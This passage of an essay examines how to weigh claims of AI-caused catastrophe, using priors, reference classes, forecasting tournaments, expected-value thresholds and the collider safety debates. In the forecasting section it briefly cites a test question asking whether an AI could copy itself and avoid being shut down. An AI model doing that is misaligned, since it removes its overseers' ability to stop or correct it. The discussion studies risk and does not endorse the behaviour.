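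| Prior probability of doom | Likelihood ratio needed for 5% | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53 in favour | 19,000 in favour |
| 1% | 5 in favour | 1,900 in favour |
| 10% | 2 against | 171 in favour |
| 50% | 19 against | 19 in favour |
| 90% | 171 against | 2 in favour |

Someone who starts at 90% would be right, given that start, to consider 5% the reckless figure. The two figures in every row differ by a factor of 19 × 19, or 361. If two people have the same evidence, agree about how strong it is, and end up at 5% and 95%, their prior odds must have differed by that same factor. One might have started at 1% and the other at 78%. Neither has mishandled the evidence, so they need to discuss their starting points rather than call each other overconfident.

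Gao said that people who make this argument often do go on to discuss the prior. They say that 95% is a big claim only under the other side's reference class, and that 5% would be the overconfident figure if the reference class were all cases in which something more intelligent emerged. Gao called this "reference class tennis" and said that in his experience it convinces nobody.

### Choosing a reference class

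The doubters in Gao's account put AI doom in the class of past predictions of doom. If we count 200 such predictions, all of which failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%. Gao recommended using reference classes that have consistently led people to good decisions in real life. For claims about the end of the world, he thought this meant the class of claims by crackpots and scammers. The respondent agreed that this is reasonable for someone who has heard about extinction only from such people and has never looked into AI, but denied that it is a general rule of reasoning or the right rule for the two of them.

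The respondent had the stronger argument on this point. A record of failed predictions helps a listener decide how much to trust a stranger, but once the listener has examined the arguments, it matters much less who usually makes them.

Another reference class is new technologies. People have made many thousands of inventions, and none has killed everyone. With 10,000 of them, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.01% chance that the next one will. A worried person could object that hardly any of those inventions had the power to do so, and that we should count only the ones that might, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. With two cases and no extinctions, the rule gives 25%. This second figure mostly reflects what the rule assumes before there is any data, but the first isn't much better, because it counts harmless inventions like the zip fastener as evidence that AI is safe.

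People who expect doom prefer the reference class of species that encountered a more capable one. After humans reached Australia, it lost more than four fifths of its genera of large mammals, and the Americas lost nearly as large a share. Changes in climate may have contributed. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about a fifth. Rats and pigeons have thrived among humans. So this class can also support almost any estimate, depending on whether people facing AI would be more like the large mammals that died out or the species that thrived.

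Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the choice among them matters little when the reasonable ones give similar frequencies. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will go over budget can get a useful answer from bridges, tunnels, or large public projects in general. For AI catastrophe, the answers range from 0.01% to well over half, so the choice of class largely determines the conclusion.

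In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he thought it had come to cover everything from extrapolating a trend to distrusting ideas that sound weird. He thought people should instead name the method they were using and give their reasons for it.

The same advice helps with reference classes. Someone who says that new technologies don't kill everyone could explain why they haven't. One reason is that accidents with new machines usually start small and leave survivors, who improve the design. We can then ask whether accidents with AI would also start small. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of humans in Australia could explain that humans took the land and killed the animals for food, and that the animals couldn't stop them. We can then ask what an AI would want that people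 need, and whether people could stop it. These questions are hard, but we could find evidence about them, whereas no observation could show whether AI is "really" a technology or a species.

Specific reasons also have a weakness, because a clever person can always find some. Reference classes became popular with forecasters because people who reason from the details of their own project repeatedly underestimate how long it will take. Checking how often something happened in many similar cases helps correct that habit. AI lacks similar cases, so the check is weak, and the argument has to rely on specific reasons more than a careful forecaster would like.

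How extraordinary a claim looks also depends on whether it predicts a technology or a catastrophe the technology might cause. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) accepts Sagan's maxim but argues that "transformative AI in the next few decades", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, is less extraordinary than it sounds. Someone could agree with him completely and still assign a low prior to this AI killing everyone.

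### Thorstad and Chappell on the burden of proof

David Thorstad, the critic of arguments about power-seeking AI, has used the maxim against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do today. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) lists several longtermist claims that he says most observers regard as extraordinary. One is that humanity currently faces a very high existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or another permanent disaster. He thinks it isn't enough to show that such claims are physically possible or that a few considerations suggest them.

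Thorstad illustrates the problem with two cases from outside longtermism. The first is Robin Hanson's view that some UFO sightings probably involve real and amazing devices, whether from Earth or elsewhere. Hanson thinks observer error can explain only a modest share of the most dramatic reports. Thorstad replies that observer error is the usual explanation for sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot, and that Hanson gives little argument against it for UFOs. This complaint fits the Bayesian reading well, because craft far beyond known technology have a low prior, and a report has only a modest likelihood ratio when people often misjudge odd things in the sky.

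In the second case, Yudkowsky decided from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Thorstad calls this extraordinary too, although he accepts that governments can get economic policy badly wrong. The claim that a central bank kept money too tight is fairly ordinary, because it breaks no deep regularity. Saying that this cost trillions is a stronger claim than saying it cost something, so it needs additional evidence about the amount. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky relied on, agreed that a looser policy raised Japan's output but thought that trillions was too high.

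Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) looks more closely at the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon become very low. Longtermists have a reason to want this to be true. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries on average, so preventing one disaster would not secure a vast future. Thorstad says that the versions behind the highest estimates of value make four claims:

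- Existential risk this century is around 10–20%.
- It will fall dramatically within a few centuries.
- The fall will be by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- The risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad argues that these claims should start with a low prior because they are implausible, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to raise it much. His main complaint is that some longtermists answer neither point and instead reply that the hypothesis surely deserves at least a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and that this is enough when so much is at stake. He objects that the 1% itself needs an argument, which is a separate issue from whether a 1% probability would justify acting.

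To show why, he invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible, but he would put its probability below 10^−100. People can think up any number of such futures, and because at most one can happen, most must have tiny probabilities. So he concludes that a strong claim about the far future has a trivial probability by default.

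At most 100 mutually exclusive futures can each have a probability of 1% or higher, but that limit doesn't show which futures they are. One person in the discussion of Thorstad's post pointed out that the carols scenario is far more specific than the time of perils. Risk could fall in many ways. People have a lasting reason to want it to fall, since hardly anyone wants to die in a disaster, but no similar reason to bring about endless carols.

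All four claims have to be true, so multiplying their probabilities gives a better idea of a reasonable figure. If each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.8%, close to the 1% that Thorstad objects to. For the probability of all four to be as low as 10^−15, the average chance at each step would have to be about one in 5,600. Someone could defend a number that low for one of the steps, such as a billion years without exception. But it would be a very confident statement about the far future and would need an argument as much as the 1% does.

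Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that several of Thorstad's own assumptions seem extremely implausible to him. For example, he takes Thorstad to assume that people could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years, and he can't imagine being so sure about technology even a few centuries ahead. He thinks that nobody is entitled to treat their own priors as the default and demand extensive arguments from everyone else, and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to give that person a reason.

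He also said that Thorstad had misread his 1% figure, which was meant to illustrate how expected value works to people who already found such a figure plausible. He had been objecting to an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", as if that settled the matter. The objection has some force, because "inconclusive" can describe a case for a probability of 10% or one for a probability of 10^−100. Thorstad answered that he leaves specific probabilities out of academic papers because he hasn't given enough grounds for any particular one.

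Chappell is right about persuasion, but sceptics need his advice too. A sceptic who wants longtermists to lower their probability from 1% to 10^−15 has as much explaining to do as a longtermist who wants sceptics to raise theirs by as much. Even if neither prior is the default, one can be better than the other. A prior can be incoherent, for instance if it gives 1% each to more than 100 mutually exclusive futures, and it can ignore known frequencies. Thorstad's argument shows that a detailed claim can't get a probability of 1% merely because somebody has thought of it.

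### What happened when forecasters compared their reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, has run experiments that gave people a good chance to settle their priors through discussion. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes the first large one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy or superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

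Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) explains that the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates both groups could accept. This mostly failed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

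Even one person's estimate of such a risk can be unstable. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when researchers asked for a percentage, but roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they asked for it in the form "1 in X". The gut estimates of both sceptics and worried people may therefore depend partly on how the question is worded.

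Alexander suspected that many participants in the tournament were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this in a smaller study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

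Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. Between the start and the end, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

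The final medians are odds of about 1:830 and 1:4, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move the median sceptic to the worried group's figure. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap on average.

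They also gave an example of how informative the better questions were. A sceptic who starts at 1% would go up to 3.4% if the question turned out one way and down to 0.4% if it turned out the other. Going from 1% to 3.4% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Going from 1% to 20% would take a ratio of 25, or two or three independent pieces of evidence of that strength, all favouring the claim.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents.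 These are the rival reference classes again, and eight weeks of discussion did not reconcile them.

The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Discussing the results, one reader thought the worried side had to rely on such arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could point to the record. Another replied that this explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make them reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if an argument can't raise the estimates of a group of good forecasters even to 1%, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The worried group, however, held that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, which would make the argument for safety the one with many steps.

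The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, highlights this result. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would do one of several terrible things in that time. However, the list was broader than before, and included the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in people's well-being as well as extinction.

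If the sceptics' 30% were spread over the thousand years at a constant hazard rate, the chance of a bad outcome before 2100 would be 2.7%, more than twenty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. So they must have expected the danger to grow later, or thought most of the bad outcomes would fall short of permanent collapse, or both. Their other answers support the first explanation. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045.

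By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

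This counts against the assumption that the world changes slowly, at least for AI. But across all the questions, a simple rule that predicted no change was at least as accurate as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. There was practically no correlation between people's accuracy and how high they put the risk of extinction, so checking who was right about 2025 does little to show whom to trust about 2100.

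Agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive may not even help. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast both when artificial general intelligence would arrive and AI's overall impact on society.

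## How the size of a possible loss bears on inquiry and action

By the end of the 2023 study of disagreements about AI, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Someone could accept that figure and still want governments to spend a lot on prevention, because a precaution can be worth its cost at a lower probability when the possible loss is larger.

Suppose a town can guarantee that its dam won't fail by spending $1 million to strengthen it. L is the damage a failure would do.

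| | The dam would have failed | The dam would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | Lose $1 million | Lose $1 million |
| Leave it alone | Lose L | Lose nothing |

If the probability of failure is p, leaving the dam alone costs p × L on average. Strengthening it is cheaper when p × L is more than $1 million, so the threshold is

p = $1 million / L

If a failure would flood some fields and do $10 million of damage, the town should act only if the probability of failure, p, is above 10%. If it would destroy a city and do $100 billion of damage, a p of one in 100,000 is enough. The size of the loss changes the threshold for acting but not p, because the concrete is the same in both cases.

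Lewis, in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical.

The threshold is higher if the precaution is unreliable. If strengthening prevented only one failure in a hundred, p would have to be a hundred times as high to justify the same spending. Arguments for acting on a small chance of extinction are often weak on this point, since the people who make them may have little idea whether their remedy would work.

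### When a large claim deserves checking

The town could also hire an engineer to inspect the dam first. Suppose p is 0.1% and the engineer can find out for certain whether the dam will fail. The most the town should pay for the inspection is the difference between its average loss without the information and its average loss with it.

| Damage if the dam fails | Probability above which strengthening pays | Most the inspection is worth |
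|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $9,000 |
| $100 million | 1% | $99,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $999,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | $999,000 |

Without an inspection, the town would leave the dam alone if the possible damage were below $1 billion. An inspection then protects the town against an unlikely loss, so it is worth more the larger that loss would be. Above $1 billion, the town would strengthen the dam anyway, so an inspection can only save it from doing unnecessary work. The inspection is then worth just under $1 million, however large the possible damage.

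The respondent on LessWrong who thought bigger claims were more worth the time to investigate was right up to a point. When a precaution is easy, people should often take it without investigating, as when they smell gas and open a window. The value of investigating keeps rising up to much larger possible losses if the precaution is expensive. If strengthening the dam cost $1 billion, an inspection would become more valuable until the possible damage reached $1 trillion.

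In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) finds similar reasoning in Plato. Meno doubts that inquiry can ever lead to knowledge, and Socrates replies that people are better off trying. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort that a failed inquiry wastes, trying is rational even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

This treats each claim as if it were the only one. Someone who hears 500 alarming claims a year and needs 20 hours to check each one would have to spend 10,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760. They have to choose which claims to check, and they should consider how likely a few hours of reading is to change what they do, as well as how large the claimed loss is. Leo Gao's demand for costly signals is one way to choose.

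But one person's check can serve everyone, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's orbit. It can therefore be sensible for almost everybody to ignore a claim even though somebody should examine it. Gao's rule is good advice for a busy reader but would be bad advice for a government or a research funder, because if they follow it too, there may be nobody left to examine the claim.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

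The town had to choose between two actions, but people also talk about accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that this should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". We should require much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

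By the same arithmetic, if wrongly calling a drug safe does 999 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, we should call it safe only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the buckles, a probability above 50% is enough.

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, later insisted that there had never been any chance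 of such a reaction.

Rudner's argument, which makes the required evidence depend on what is at stake, gives the bigness heuristic only limited support. It supports demanding more evidence for a prediction of catastrophe only when wrongly believing the prediction would be a worse mistake than wrongly dismissing it, as it would be for someone about to sell their house because they expect the world to end. In Rudner's example, the claim that needs strong evidence is that the drug is safe. The worse the poisoning would be, the less evidence of poison we should need before withholding the drug.

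False alarms can also harm whole countries. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated about 45 million people, but no pandemic occurred. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

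A flu as deadly as that of 1918 would have killed more than a million Americans, so even a 1% chance of one meant over 10,000 expected deaths. That was a good reason to make the vaccine, but a weaker one to inject people before the virus spread. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour storing the flu vaccine until then. Waiting would have meant less protection if the virus had spread quickly, but it would have let officials learn more before exposing millions of people to the side effects.

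Jeffrey objected to Rudner that the seriousness of being wrong about a hypothesis depends on the decision it informs. If a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus, the probability may be high enough to inoculate monkeys with it but too low to inoculate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientific law may be relevant to thousands of decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. Jeffrey therefore suggested that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, though he didn't consider this a fully satisfactory account of science.

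Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises. His argument isn't convincing as it stands, because someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But a scientist who publishes a probability has to decide when to stop checking it, and should check more carefully if lives depend on the number.

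Philosophers call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk. In *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, Henschen traces the phrase to Carl Hempel. Dressel questions whether the argument works in principle, but reports that many specialists now reject the idea of value-free science. Jeffrey's proposal has a clear advantage for predictions of catastrophe. If a forecaster reports a probability of 1%, readers can combine it with their own view of how bad the catastrophe would be. If the forecaster says only that the danger is "real", readers can't tell how much the word reflects the probability and how much it reflects the forecaster's concern.

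### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even a carefully calculated probability has a limitation, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that gives the probability of X can give it only on the assumption that its own argument is sound, which is P(X | A). The probability we want is

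P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would hardly change an estimated risk of 10%.

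A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but most were rounding or copying mistakes, many of which would not change the conclusion.

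An estimate can be flawed in its calculation, in its model of the particular situation, or in the theory behind the model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

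Uncertainty about an argument can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that if a report gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other value will be higher. The same correction lowers a very high estimate. If an argument implies a 95% chance of doom, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of doom if it is flawed, the overall chance of doom is about 67%. People who apply this correction to reassuring reports should therefore apply it to alarming arguments too.

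Ord and colleagues also allow for the chance that they are wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and only a 10% chance that their own figure of one in a million is, the overall probability is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### The safety of particle colliders

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space, and that if these made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and blown them up.

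That argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the general argument from cosmic rays took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. After correcting for it, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

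Ord and colleagues use this as an example of experts missing a flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows that finding a flaw doesn't necessarily reveal a danger, since the corrected limit was lower than the original. The correction could also contain mistakes.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create small black holes that could consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) responded with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no ill effects. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes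 made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Several arguments for the same conclusion are much more reliable together than alone if they would fail for different reasons. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But the three arguments here all depend on current physics, so their failures may not be independent.

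Ord and colleagues then calculate how safe the collider would have to be. If we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 × 10^−7. If the safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument. The collider has since run for years without disaster, which is almost no evidence about whether they were right, because there would almost certainly have been no disaster even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

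### What to believe if the argument fails

The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. For a report that says one in a billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed:

| P(X given a flawed argument) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| One in a million | 2 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | 1 in a million |
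| One in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

When an argument turns out to be worthless, we go back to what we would have believed without it. P(X | not A) is therefore close to a prior probability of catastrophe, and people who disagreed about that prior before reading the report will still disagree. Someone who thinks large disasters are improbable because they are large will choose a row near the top. The formula doesn't prove them wrong, but it does show that they can't use the report's own figure of one in a billion to support their choice.

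Other evidence can help. Dropping a pencil obviously could not plausibly destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues add that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For a collider, one could count earlier experiments that reached new energies without harm, though there have been too few to justify a figure like one in a million on their own.

Ignorance alone is not a reason to assign a high probability. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* objects to the argument that someone who knows little about a subject would be overconfident to go below 10%. Their lack of knowledge doesn't affect the true frequency, which could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

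The post's main example is satellite tracking. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within ten metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will hit head-on. If the tracking error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten metres, a simple one-dimensional calculation gives a 68% chance of collision. With a standard deviation of a kilometre, it gives 0.8%, so worse tracking data make a collision look less likely.

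Some commenters saw no paradox, because satellites rarely collide and someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should give a low probability. They are right about the probability, but 0.8% from poor tracking calls for a different response from 0.8% based on precise measurements. Better tracking could easily change the first figure to 68% or practically zero, so it is worth paying for. Dodging every time the data are poor would waste fuel, and one commenter noted that some of the manoeuvres would cause collisions.

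*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* goes further and rejects the habit of giving unprecedented disasters at least a 1% or 5% chance. It argues that probabilities in large systems often get very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 40 coins all land heads is less than one in a trillion. It adds that past industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns, and takes this as evidence that AI will too, long before superintelligence.

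There is no general minimum of 1%, since people can correctly assign much lower probabilities when they understand how an outcome comes about, as with lotteries. But the coin calculation assumes that the coins are fair. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 40 coins are two-headed, the chance of 40 heads is also about one in a thousand. And if all we know about an outcome in a large system is that its probability is close to 0 or 1, we still have to work out which of the two it is close to.

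### How much weight a high-stakes model deserves

The possibility of being wrong matters for expected value as well. Yetter-Chappell, in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, builds on Ord and colleagues to argue that we shouldn't judge what is at stake by the model we find most plausible. Suppose we give 99% weight to a model on which a project saves 100 lives and 1% to a model on which it saves ten million. The expected number of lives saved is

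0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,099

and the model that is probably false supplies nearly all of it. So a critic can't show that the expected stakes are low just by showing that they are probably low.

Yetter-Chappell applies this to David Thorstad's criticism of the "time of perils" hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is probably false, as Thorstad argued, it could still account for most of the expected value of preventing extinction. Yetter-Chappell allows two exceptions. An equally credible model might imply an equally large loss from the same action, or the high-stakes model might have a vanishingly small probability. He uses the second exception to dismiss Pascal's mugger.

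One participant in the discussion of his post worried that expecting a very long future also requires overconfidence, because the risk of extinction in distant centuries would have to be almost zero. The participant later withdrew this worry after noticing that the risk in century N needs to fall only in proportion to 1/N. The chance of surviving N centuries is then about 1/N, so the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

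The sum grows extremely slowly, however, reaching only about 17 over a billion years, or ten million centuries. A decline of this kind therefore makes the stakes enormous only if the population also grows enormously or the future lasts vastly longer than a billion years, and either assumption needs its own support.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward would be infinite, and critics answered that a different god might punish them for it. Both possibilities have infinite stakes, so we have to ask how probable each one is to choose between them.

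He adds that the argument that a small probability is enough weakens when people use it repeatedly. A case for longtermism may need one such probability for the time of perils, another for a huge future population and more for disputed views about ethics. If eight assumptions each have a 1% chance given the ones before, the chance that all of them hold is 10^−16. The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore any probability below 5 × 10^−16. Someone who maximises expected value would count it, but would have to divide the stakes by ten quadrillion.

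Yetter-Chappell agrees that people may give a model a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it is warranted. In the project example, reducing the second model's weight from 1% to one in a billion lowers the expected benefit from about 100,000 lives to about 100. The model predicts a benefit of ten million lives whichever weight we give it, so we can't use that number to determine which weight is right.
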